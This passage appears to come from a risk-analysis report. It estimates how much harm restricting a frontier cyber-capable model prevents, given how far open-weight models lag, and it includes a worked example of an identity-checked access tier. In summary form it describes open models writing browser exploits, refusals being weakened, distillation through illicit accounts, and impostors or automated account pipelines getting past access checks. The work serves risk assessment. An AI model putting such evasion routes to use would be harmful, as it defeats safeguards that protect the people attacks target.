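A rival's model is a substitute for a restricted one only if misusers can use it for the harmful task. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing in July 2026, but OpenAI kept the model's strongest security abilities behind trusted access. Someone Anthropic had turned away would have faced similar checks at OpenAI, so GPT-5.6 did not end the protection that Anthropic's restriction provided.

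Researchers usually measure a lag from the release of the closed model, but $T$ runs from the start of the period the estimate covers. If open models trail by seven months and the restricted model came out four months ago, about three months of protection remain.

When $T$ is uncertain, averaging the estimates before capping each at 12 months can overstate the protection a restriction gives in a year. Suppose 4, 7 and 16 months are equally likely. Their average is nine months, or 75% of the year, but capping the 16 at 12 lowers the average to 7.7 months, or 64%. Each actor type also needs its own $T$, because a state may build a substitute for its own use long before an opportunist can download one.

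Restricting a series of models can provide protection for longer than restricting any one of them. If a developer releases a stronger restricted model every four months and open models trail by six months, the newest restricted model is always ahead of them. The restrictions then keep preventing whatever harm the latest six months of progress would add.

### Choosing the capability

General benchmarks average many skills, and open-weight models have caught up on some security tasks much sooner than on others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, in which AI systems looked for planted flaws in web applications. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu)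 released in August. The table's third set of results comes from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Capability | Open-weight model | Closed models in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted flaws in web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93% per run | Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of five: 86% |
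| Writing complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Attacking a small simulated company network from start to finish | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | Two most capable models: 6 and 7 of 10 |

A restriction that only stopped people from finding simple web flaws would have had almost no protective value by November, but one that stopped them from running whole network attacks still had a good deal of value in July. The web test included no Claude models, so it is weaker evidence about Mythos than the other two tests.

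Results also differ between real targets. The research organisation Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that browser makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each attack cost about $1,000 and took 12 to 48 hours to develop. The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000 of spending. By the autumn, criminals targeting people with out-of-date Firefox therefore had a substitute for Mythos. The Chrome result doesn't prove that Mythos would have done better, because testing that would require giving both models the same target and budget.

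### When substitutes arrive gradually

Let $s(t)$ be the share of the restricted model's added chance of success that the best substitute offers at time $t$, in months. The adjustment becomes:

$$V_{\text{adjusted}} = V_{\text{year}} \times \frac{1}{12}\int_0^{12} \left(1 - s(t)\right) dt$$

Suppose $s$ stays at zero for two months and then rises steadily to 1 by month eight. The restriction gives the equivalent of five months of full protection, so it prevents the same $25 million as it would if a perfect substitute appeared after five months. If a substitute instead offers 40% of the advantage from the first day and rises steadily to 100% by month eight, the restriction gives the equivalent of only 2.4 months and prevents $12 million. An analyst who counted all eight months until a complete match would estimate $40 million in either case.

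The open-weight models of summer 2026 followed a similar path. ExploitBench, the benchmark behind the V8 results in the table, gives a model 41 recent flaws and scores how far it gets towards taking control of the program. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In the joint evaluation, GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, scored 24%, and Kimi K3, whose weights were due in late July, scored 32%. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3 as 54%. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work.

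Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April. If each substitute provides a share of its advantage equal to the substitute's score divided by Mythos Preview's, the restriction still protected 58% of the advantage from mid-June, 44% from late July and 5% from the end of August. If the advantage was fully protected before mid-June, protection over the first year adds up to about 119 days of full protection, or 33% of the year. Counting only GLM-5.3 as a substitute gives about 154 days, or 42%. Both totals are rough, because the scores come from different set-ups and earlier open models did not score zero.

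Dividing scores this way fails when a partial skill is useless to the attacker. Kimi K3 reached more than half of Mythos Preview's score but never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. For an attacker who needs code execution, $s$ was still near zero in July, and Kimi K3 changed little. The analyst should therefore set $s$ from the step the attacker needs and use the overall score only as a check.

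### How far behind open models are

Three organisations have published most of the usable estimates of how far other models lag behind the leading ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its measurements since 2025, and CAISI compares Chinese with American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the main comparison from the UK's AISI, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short security tasks and on simulated networks.

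| Tester and date | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

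CAISI based its two July figures on the release dates of the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched. Its May estimate is in CAISI (2026), and the newest cyber figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen, which would make it look closer to the frontier than it is. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but when CAISI gave it a private software-engineering test, it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

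The lag also depends on the kind of task. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks and a model almost seven months older on the simulated networks. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has few such networks. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. The researcher Sebastian Raschka measures it on the day an open model is released, counting back to when a closed model had reached the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most open models came out two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in early December, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before it. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open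 model had appeared. A release-day figure is therefore the lowest in the cycle and understates $T$.

The lag may now be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months and attributes the widening to tighter US limits on Chinese companies' access to rented chips and to American developers' stronger defences against distillation. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* names advanced chips and memory as the main constraint on Chinese developers. But Z.ai's jump on ExploitBench between June and August came from further training of the same underlying model, so one release could shorten the lag again.

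For a cyber model released in December 2026, six and a half months is a reasonable central value for the lag $T$, with four and nine as the low and high cases. Anterola and colleagues' figures imply that trusted access to a Mythos-level model prevents about $67.6 billion of harm a year compared with an API open to anyone. Adjusting for the lag reduces this to about $37 billion, with a range from $23 billion to $51 billion. The range reflects only the uncertainty about the lag, not the much larger uncertainty about total damage.

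No comparable estimate of the lag exists for dangerous biology. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but the test did not score whether the answers were right. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

Other models come closest to matching restricted ones in general science. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, and 75% on olympiad problems, while Mythos Preview scored 93% and 83%. Scores this close suggest that restricting access to scientific knowledge may be useful for only a short time. However, they are little guide to whether a model can give a novice the practical help needed over months in a laboratory.

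### Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Taken literally, the forecast is still open, because the six-to-twelve-month window began on 2 December 2026 and ends on 2 June 2027.

The most dangerous part of the forecast came true early. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than three months after Anthropic's announcement, and in Anthropic's test the model wrote almost as many complete V8 exploits as Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found it could weaken the model's refusals while keeping most of its ordinary ability. For this capability, the restriction on Mythos Preview gave less than five months of protection.

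On other measures, GLM-5.3 looks less equal to Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, if counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, or at about the time Mythos Preview appeared if counted from the October analysis. On Anthropic's harder internal exploitation benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of 100 tasks, which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never done.

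The prediction that "many" companies would reach this level is further from coming true. OpenAI had reached a similar level by the summer, but it was already close, since AISI had named GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as the two big jumps of April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was clearly weaker. By August, Z.ai was the only new company with a good claim to have caught up, and only in exploit writing.

Anthropic did not define "Mythos-class", so the forecast will be hard to score in June. Forecasters could define it using AISI's simulated attacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview completed the 32-step company network attack in six of ten attempts and an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. A forecaster could count the companies whose models match both results, then check which of those models anyone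 can use without vetting.

A shorter forecast has been more accurate so far. In May, Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that organisations had three to five months before attackers caught up, according to Yellow's *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. The weights of GLM-5.3 became available within that period.

### Whether a few months are worth having

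Some security researchers think a lead this short is worth little. The company AISLE gave eight models the code containing a FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. All eight found the flaw, including a small open model that costs $0.11 per million tokens, as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports. This was much easier than what Mythos did, because AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code. One of the small models that found the flaw also judged a different flawed sample from OpenBSD to be safe.

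Saxe makes a stronger case in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that most cybercrime does not depend on any single difficult task, so criminals gain more from a fairly good model that they can run privately, without guardrails, at every stage of a break-in than from the best one. If that is right, restricting the very best model removes only a small part of the harm, even while no other model matches it. The added chance of success, $u$ in the equation, would then be small from the first day, and a longer lag would not help much.

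The opposing argument is that the lead gives defenders time to make repairs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have always had the advantage because they need only one flaw that the defenders missed. If a model can find every kind of flaw that a skilled human can, defenders can remove them cheaply and the advantage shrinks. The best evidence for this is Mozilla's early use of Mythos Preview on Firefox. The flaws Mozilla fixed in April were still fixed in September, when GLM-5.3 was available to everyone, so a temporary restriction can have a lasting benefit.

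But GLM-5.3 also broke six successive releases of Firefox. The attacks relied on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, and on one previously unknown flaw that Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. A head start in finding flaws didn't remove the delay in delivering fixes. The delay is longer elsewhere. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, observes that a hospital can't change its practices in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

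Anthropic now expects only a short time between finding a flaw and other models finding it too. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because other models increasingly find the same ones, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Few of the reported open-source flaws have been fixed so far, so many maintainers are not using the time they have.

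Distillation through illicit accounts may shorten the lead further. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and similar behaviour alone would not prove distillation. If the suspicion is right, access checks on ordinary accounts also help protect the restricted models. In the $60 million example, distillation that cut the lag from seven months to five would reduce the restriction's protective value by $10 million. The restricted tier's pass-through rate would not reflect that loss, because nobody got into the tier.

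### Evidence that would settle it

An experiment could measure how much defenders gained from early access to a restricted model. Soon after a strong open-weight model comes out, testers would run it on two versions of the same software, one from the day the restricted programme began and one from the day the open model was released. They would do the same for comparable software whose makers had no early access.

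Suppose the open model finds 100 exploitable flaws in the older versions of each group's software. In the newer versions, 70 of them are gone from the participants' software and 30 from the other group's. The programme gets credit for fixing 40 of every 100 flaws that attackers could have found with the open model. If the two groups had fixed equal numbers, the restriction would only have postponed the harm. Testers should install the software as ordinary users do, because a fix doesn't protect users who haven't received it.

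Attack records could be used to test Saxe's argument. If attacks that need advanced exploits rise soon after the release of an equally capable open model, and rise less against the programme's participants, the restriction was preventing some attacks. Saxe's argument would be supported if ordinary fraud and ransomware rose after the release of weaker open models and did not change further after the release of a stronger one.

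The effect of distillation is harder to isolate. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against it in the autumn of 2026, just as chips became harder to get, so either change could explain a longer lag for Chinese models in 2027. If those models fall behind mainly on skills that distillers used to extract, and keep pace on the rest, the defences probably caused the longer lag.

### Why biology may differ

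A head start helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. A restricted cyber model finds software flaws that programmers can repair, sometimes within days. The human immune system has no equivalent quick fix, and better vaccines or laws on screening DNA orders can take years, with or without access to the model. A lead of six months may therefore give little lasting protection.

Delay still has value when the possible harm is very large. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that AI could add 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic. Postponing that increase by six months would avoid a one-time risk of about half a percentage point. Whether this justifies refusing legitimate biologists access for six months depends on what their research would have achieved.

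Giving the wrong person access also has longer-lasting effects in biology, because a correct laboratory procedure doesn't lose its value the way a stolen exploit does once users install the fix. Someone who gets access briefly during the first month can keep the answers for years, so the pass-through rate early in a restriction matters more for biology than for cybersecurity.

The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than in cyber. Every developer has a commercial reason to improve its models at programming, and Z.ai says that hacking ability rose faster than expected as it scaled up GLM-5.3's training. Fewer developers have a reason to teach a model the laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon, which suggests a longer lag, but the close scores on general science suggest a shorter one. If $T$ could be anywhere from three months to more than a year, the time adjustment for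 a biology restriction runs from 25% to 100%. AISI or CAISI could narrow this range by giving open and closed models the same private questions about fixing failed experiments and having specialists grade the answers.

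## Combining the estimates: a worked example

An analyst who has a pass-through rate for each actor type, a misuse rate for approved users and a date for the first good substitute can combine them in a small spreadsheet. The company in this example is invented, and every input is illustrative.

The company can release its new model through an API open to anyone, or admit only people who pass an identity check. The filters would be the same under both options, except that with the identity check, 40,000 approved professionals would get looser ones. The estimate covers the first year and counts serious incidents, meaning attacks that cost their victims at least $1 million. It does not account for attacks that the approved professionals would prevent.

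| Actor type (all inputs illustrative) | Number who try in a year | Added chance of success | Incidents, open API | Pass-through rate | Incidents, identity-checked tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.005 |
| Organised criminal groups | 50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.30 |
| State-backed groups | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.2375 |
| Total | 1,055 | | 0.85 | | 0.5425 |

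Under the open API, the model adds 0.85 serious incidents a year. The identity check cuts the number of misusers with access from 1,055 to about 85, a fall of 92%, but it cuts incidents by only 36%. Opportunists are 95% of the people who try to misuse the model but account for only 12% of the incidents, so turning nearly all of them away prevents few incidents.

If 1 in 100,000 of the approved professionals misuses the model in a year, that is 0.4 people. Their added chance of success is 0.1, ten times that of a criminal group, because they are skilled, know their targets and have looser filters. They add 0.04 incidents a year, which brings the total for the tier to 0.5825. The tier therefore avoids 0.2675 incidents a year, or 31%.

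The 0.04 is added only to the tier's total because it comes from the looser filters, which nobody would have under the open API. If the approved professionals had ordinary filters, they could do the same harm under either release. The 0.04 would then be added to both totals, and the reduction would be 35%.

Finally, if an equally capable model without comparable restrictions appears after nine months, the tier prevents nothing in the last three. Incidents avoided over the year fall from 0.27 to 0.20. The share avoided stays at 31%, because the incidents that the model would add under the open API also fall, from 0.85 to 0.64. Dividing the nine-month figure of 0.20 by the full-year 0.85 would wrongly give 24%.

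### Varying one input at a time

The next table sets each input to a low and a high value while holding the others fixed. The results are for a full year, before the adjustment for a substitute, except in the last row.

| Input | Low to high | Share of incidents avoided | Incidents avoided in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists' pass-through rate | 1% to 20% | 32% to 30% | 0.27 to 0.25 |
| Criminals' pass-through rate | 30% to 90% | 49% to 14% | 0.42 to 0.12 |
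| State-backed groups' pass-through rate | 80% to 100% | 36% to 30% | 0.31 to 0.26 |
| Approved people who misuse the model each year | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 36% to −11% | 0.30 to −0.09 |
| Criminals' added chance of success | 0.005 to 0.02 | 28% to 35% | 0.17 to 0.47 |
| Months until an equal model appears | 4 to 12 | 31% throughout | 0.09 to 0.27 |

The opportunists' rate hardly affects the result, although identity checks change that rate the most. The criminals' rate has a far larger effect. The misuse rate among approved people is the only input in the table that can make the tier worse than the open API. With the other inputs unchanged, the tier becomes worse once more than about 1 in 13,000 approved people misuse the model each year. The table's range for this rate is fairly optimistic, since the rates borrowed from other vetted professions go as high as 0.4%.

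A break-even figure like 1 in 13,000 gives the company something to monitor. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends a similar exercise with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. An analyst can vary the starting probabilities to see which ones affect the final risk most, then set intermediate limits on them.

Some inputs change the number of incidents avoided much more than the share avoided. Doubling either the criminals' added chance of success or the number of criminal groups raises the number by 75% but raises the share only from 31% to 35%. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The share is therefore usually the safer figure.

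Changing one input at a time can also miss the combined effect of inputs that move together. If a model doubles criminals' chance of success, more criminals may try. Doubling either the chance or the number of groups alone raises the incidents avoided from 0.27 to 0.47, but doubling both raises them to 0.87. Righetti found a similar effect in the model of bioterrorism. Raising science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who attempt an attack to one in a million left them below 33,000. Making both changes raised expected deaths to more than 100,000 a year.

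The two most influential uncertainties in the example simply add up, so one formula covers every combination. With $q$ as the criminals' pass-through rate and $m$ as the misuse rate among approved people, the number of incidents avoided in a full year is:

$$0.6075 - 0.5q - 4000m$$

Dividing by 0.85 gives the shares in this table.

| Approved people who misuse the model each year | Criminals' rate 30% | Criminals' rate 60% | Criminals' rate 90% |
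|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 53% | 36% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49% | 31% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | −11% | −29% |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the average reduction is 19%, well below the 31% from the central inputs. The average is lower because the misuse rate could be ten times higher or lower than its central value, and the higher rate adds 0.36 incidents while the lower rate removes only 0.036.

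### Which input deserves the next hour

An uncertain input is worth studying only if the answer could change what the company does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle by recommending the experiments with the highest value of information. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) defines the value of perfect information as the expected result of deciding with full knowledge minus the expected result of deciding on present evidence. Analysts can calculate it for all inputs together or for one at a time.

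Because the identity check burdens honest customers, the company will introduce it only if it avoids at least 0.10 incidents a year. The tier avoids about 0.16 on average across the nine combinations, so on present evidence the company would introduce the check.

Suppose the company could learn the true misuse rate among approved people before it decides. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the tier causes 0.0925 more incidents than the open API on average, which is 0.1925 short of the requirement, so the company drops the plan. There is a one in three chance that this is the true rate, so learning it is worth 0.1925 ÷ 3, or about 0.064 incidents a year. If the company learns the criminals' pass-through rate instead, it changes its decision only if that rate is 90%. The shortfall is then 0.0905, so learning the pass-through rate is worth about 0.030 incidents a year.

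Learning more about the pass-through rates of opportunists and state-backed groups has no value by this measure, because even at the highest rates in the table, the tier still avoids more than 0.10 incidents a year on average. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) gives a planning example in which the same region remained the best site whatever values the uncertain inputs took, so more data on them would not have changed the choice.

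The misuse rate among approved people is therefore the more valuable one to know, but even a month's work won't be enough to measure it. If the company's monitoring catches 30% of cases and finds none in a year, the chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 falls only from 33% to 14%. The rate at which criminals succeed in getting access is quicker to measure. If skilled testers make 20 independent attempts to get access, and the company drops the tier when 16 or more succeed, the test is worth about 0.028 incidents a year, nearly as much as knowing the rate exactly. The next hour should go to planning that test, provided the testers can imitate what criminal groups do.

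The company could also reduce the uncertainty by changing the programme. If it gave looser filters to 10,000 people instead of 40,000, the tier would still avoid 0.21 incidents a year at the highest misuse rate, with the criminals' rate at 60%. Defenders would lose some protection, and the company would have to weigh that loss against the gain.

### When some incidents do more damage

Counting incidents treats a fraud that costs $1 million and an attack on a power grid as equal. The table below gives an illustrative cost for each type of incident. An incident caused by an approved person costs $10 million throughout.

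| Cost per incident: opportunists, criminals, state-backed groups | Expected harm, open API | Expected harm, identity-checked tier | Share of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for every type | $8.5 million | $5.8 million | 31% |
| $1 million, $10 million, $100 million | $30.1 million | $27.2 million | 10% |
| $100 million, $10 million, $10 million | $17.5 million | $6.3 million | 64% |

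The same tier prevents between 10% and 64% of the harm, depending on which attackers do the most damage. The second row might describe cyberattacks, where state-backed groups can reach the most important targets. The third might describe biological attacks, if a lone attacker would release something that criminals and governments would be afraid to use.

Which research is most useful can also depend on who causes the worst incidents. If state-backed groups do, raising their pass-through rate from 80% to 100% lowers the share avoided from 22% to 6%. Raising the criminals' rate from 30% to 90% lowers it only from 15% to 5%.

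Average harm is hardest to estimate when a few huge events account for most of it. Righetti compared several ways of estimating deaths in an epidemic that had already killed 10,000 people. Most gave an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowered the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. How an analyst treats events that have almost never happened can therefore change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

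*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that decision-makers may prefer an estimate of the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount to an estimate of average harm. If incidents occur independently, the tier lowers the chance of at least one serious incident in the year from 57% to 44%. With the costs in the second row, the chance of a $100 million incident falls only from 22% to 21%. A board mainly concerned about the worst incidents would find this last comparison more useful than the 31% figure.

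### Common errors

**Counting blocked accounts as prevented harm.** The check keeps out about 970 misusers. The 950 opportunists among them account for 0.095 avoided incidents, and the 20 criminal groups account for 0.20. Counting accounts is worse than counting people, because a criminal group that loses 29 of its 30 accounts adds 29 to the blocked total but still has access.

The 60% figure for criminals could come from treating two routes as independent, with 20% of groups able to get in as impostors and 50% able to buy an account. If the two sets of groups overlap completely, the figure is 50% and the tier avoids 37% of incidents. If they do not overlap at all, the figure is 70% and the tier avoids 26%. Murray and colleagues suggest explicitly including shared causes, such as the attacker's skill, in the model. Their own model omits one such link, because the number of attackers does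 not rise with their chance of success.

**Double-counting the filters.** The added chances of success in the example already account for the filters. If the filters stop 80% of misuse, an analyst might apply that 80% again to everyone who passes the identity check. Estimated incidents caused by those people would fall from 0.5425 to 0.1085, and the analyst would report a reduction of 83%. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) describes a related problem with AI assistants for biology. Two set-ups with an extra safeguard appeared to block requests selectively, but the provider's existing safeguards were responsible. The extra safeguard contributed −4.3 points in one set-up and zero in the other. An identity check should be credited only with reducing the harm that remains after filtering.

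Leaving out approved users raises the estimated reduction from 31% to 36%. The error is small, but it leaves out the main way the tier could do harm. Impostors may also obtain the looser filters. If three of the 30 criminal groups that get in obtained them, and each group's added chance of success rose from 0.01 to 0.05, they would add 0.12 incidents and the reduction would fall to 17%. Thieves who use an approved person's login belong in the pass-through rate for their own actor type, so adding them to the approved users as well would count them twice.

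The tier's estimated effect depends on what it is compared with, so the estimate should state the alternative. Compared with an open API, the tier avoids 0.27 incidents a year. If the alternative were to publish the weights, people could remove the filters, and the model would then add 4.25 incidents a year. The tier would avoid 86% of those, mostly because of the filters. Compared with no release, the tier causes 0.58 incidents a year.

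An estimate can also leave out access altogether. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that every attacker can use the model's full capabilities, which amounts to a pass-through rate of 100%. Its reason is that determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on leading models in 2025, and it proposes adding an access factor as safeguards improve. An analyst who uses its estimates for an identity-checked tier has to add that factor.

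### Reporting a range with its reasons

A bare range such as "−29% to 53%" is accurate for the nine combinations but of little use, because it doesn't tell readers what would have to be true for either end to be right. A better statement for the invented company would be:

Compared with an API that has the same filters but is open to anyone, the identity-checked tier would prevent about 31% of the serious incidents that the model would add in its first year. That is 0.20 incidents if an equally capable model appears after nine months. The reduction is 49% if only 30% of criminal groups get access, and 14% if 90% do. If more than about 1 in 13,000 approved people misuse the model each year, the tier causes more incidents than it prevents. Averaged over our uncertainty about both rates, the reduction is 19%.

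The company should state the date, the model and the filters in force. It should also give the source of each input and say whether it measured the input, borrowed it from another field or guessed it. In the example, a reader with better evidence on criminal groups can then replace that number and recalculate the result.

It is safer to use central values for the main estimate and show the cautious case beside it. Choosing the most cautious value for every input would protect the company from accusations of optimism, but it can reverse the result. In the example, taking the worst tested value for all three pass-through rates and for the misuse rate turns the 31% reduction into a 32% increase, which would lead the company to abandon a tier that probably helps. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

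### How a reviewer can test the estimate

A reviewer can find many mistakes by entering extreme values. If every pass-through rate is 100% and no approved person misuses the model, the estimated reduction should be zero, but the version that counts the filters twice would still show 80%. If every pass-through rate is zero, only the 0.04 incidents from approved people should remain. The reduction should then be 95%, and a result of 100% would mean those incidents were left out.

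Before looking at the company's result, the reviewer should also replace its inputs with their own. Righetti put the model into an online calculator for six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Each entered a low and a high value for every input, saw the model's result, and could give a different overall estimate if they thought the model was wrong. They then saw one another's reasoning and could revise their estimates. For one future AI scenario, their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.6%, compared with Righetti's 1.0%. Some participants' ranges for the same input did not overlap. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so the closeness of the medians is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

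A company can check whether a reviewer is paying attention by planting errors. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and their justifications. The expert objected to all three. They tested only one reviewer, but the test is easy to copy. The invented company could send its reviewer a version of the estimates with a criminal pass-through rate of 6% instead of 60% and see whether the reviewer questions it.

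The panel should include skilled forecasters as well as specialists. Superforecasters predicted the results of a trial of AI help with laboratory work more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. Specialists can also be badly wrong about when a capability will arrive. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Such an error would make the protection seem to last longer than it will, so a reviewer should ask for recent test results to support the estimated date when an equally capable model will appear.

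AI models can act as extra reviewers, but they are better at estimating some inputs than others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compared language models playing the part of experts with human experts on one ransomware scenario. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In the invented case, an AI reviewer might therefore give a useful second opinion on the criminals' 60% but could seriously underestimate the number of groups.

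## Checking the estimate once the restriction is in force

A company that has introduced a restriction can compare its estimate with the number of incidents that follow, but serious misuse is too rare for this to be a strong test. For the invented company, the chance of a year with no serious incident is 43% under the open API and 56% under the identity-checked tier, so a first year without one is only weak evidence that the tier works. Even if the company knew the open API's rate exactly, it would need about 65 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Estimates for catastrophes are even harder to check, since a catastrophe with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance of not happening in ten years.

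### What a ban count leaves open

Companies have plenty of data on banned accounts, but the number of bans depends on both how much abuse there is and how much of it the company detects. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Anthropic gives no reason for the rise. Abuse may have grown nearly eightfold while the detection rate stayed the same, but a rise in the detection rate from 10% to 79% with no growth in abuse would produce the same figures.

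| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The count also mixes very different users. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, opening an account from an unsupported country is grounds for a ban, so a student in Shanghai can count the same as an extortion gang. The violations covered may also have changed, since Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only the Usage Policy for the first half of 2025, whereas later editions add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Automated sign-ups inflate the count further. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group,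 which tracks hackers for Google, described pipelines that register accounts automatically and cycle through them, so one operator can receive thousands of bans.

The appeals column suggests that the extra bans were less accurate. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled, after staying at 3% to 4% since Anthropic (2025) began publishing it. More lenient reviewers could also explain the rise. The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4% of all bans, but fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, and a reseller with a thousand spare accounts has little reason to appeal.

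The ambiguity remains even when looking only at dangerous accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score was the sum of points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, but the researchers say better detection may have contributed. The sample also may not represent all banned hackers, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic had enough detail about to classify the techniques used.

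A successful identity check could produce a rise of the same size. Suppose a company bans 1,000 hackers a year, 330 of them dangerous. If a new check keeps out 60% of the others and none of the dangerous ones, the dangerous share rises from 33% to 55%, although nobody has become more dangerous. The accounts that Guru and colleagues studied predate Anthropic's identity checks, so the checks did not cause the rise they found. Their scores are therefore a useful baseline, provided Anthropic scores later accounts in the same way and compares the number of dangerous accounts as well as their share.

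### Measures that move within months

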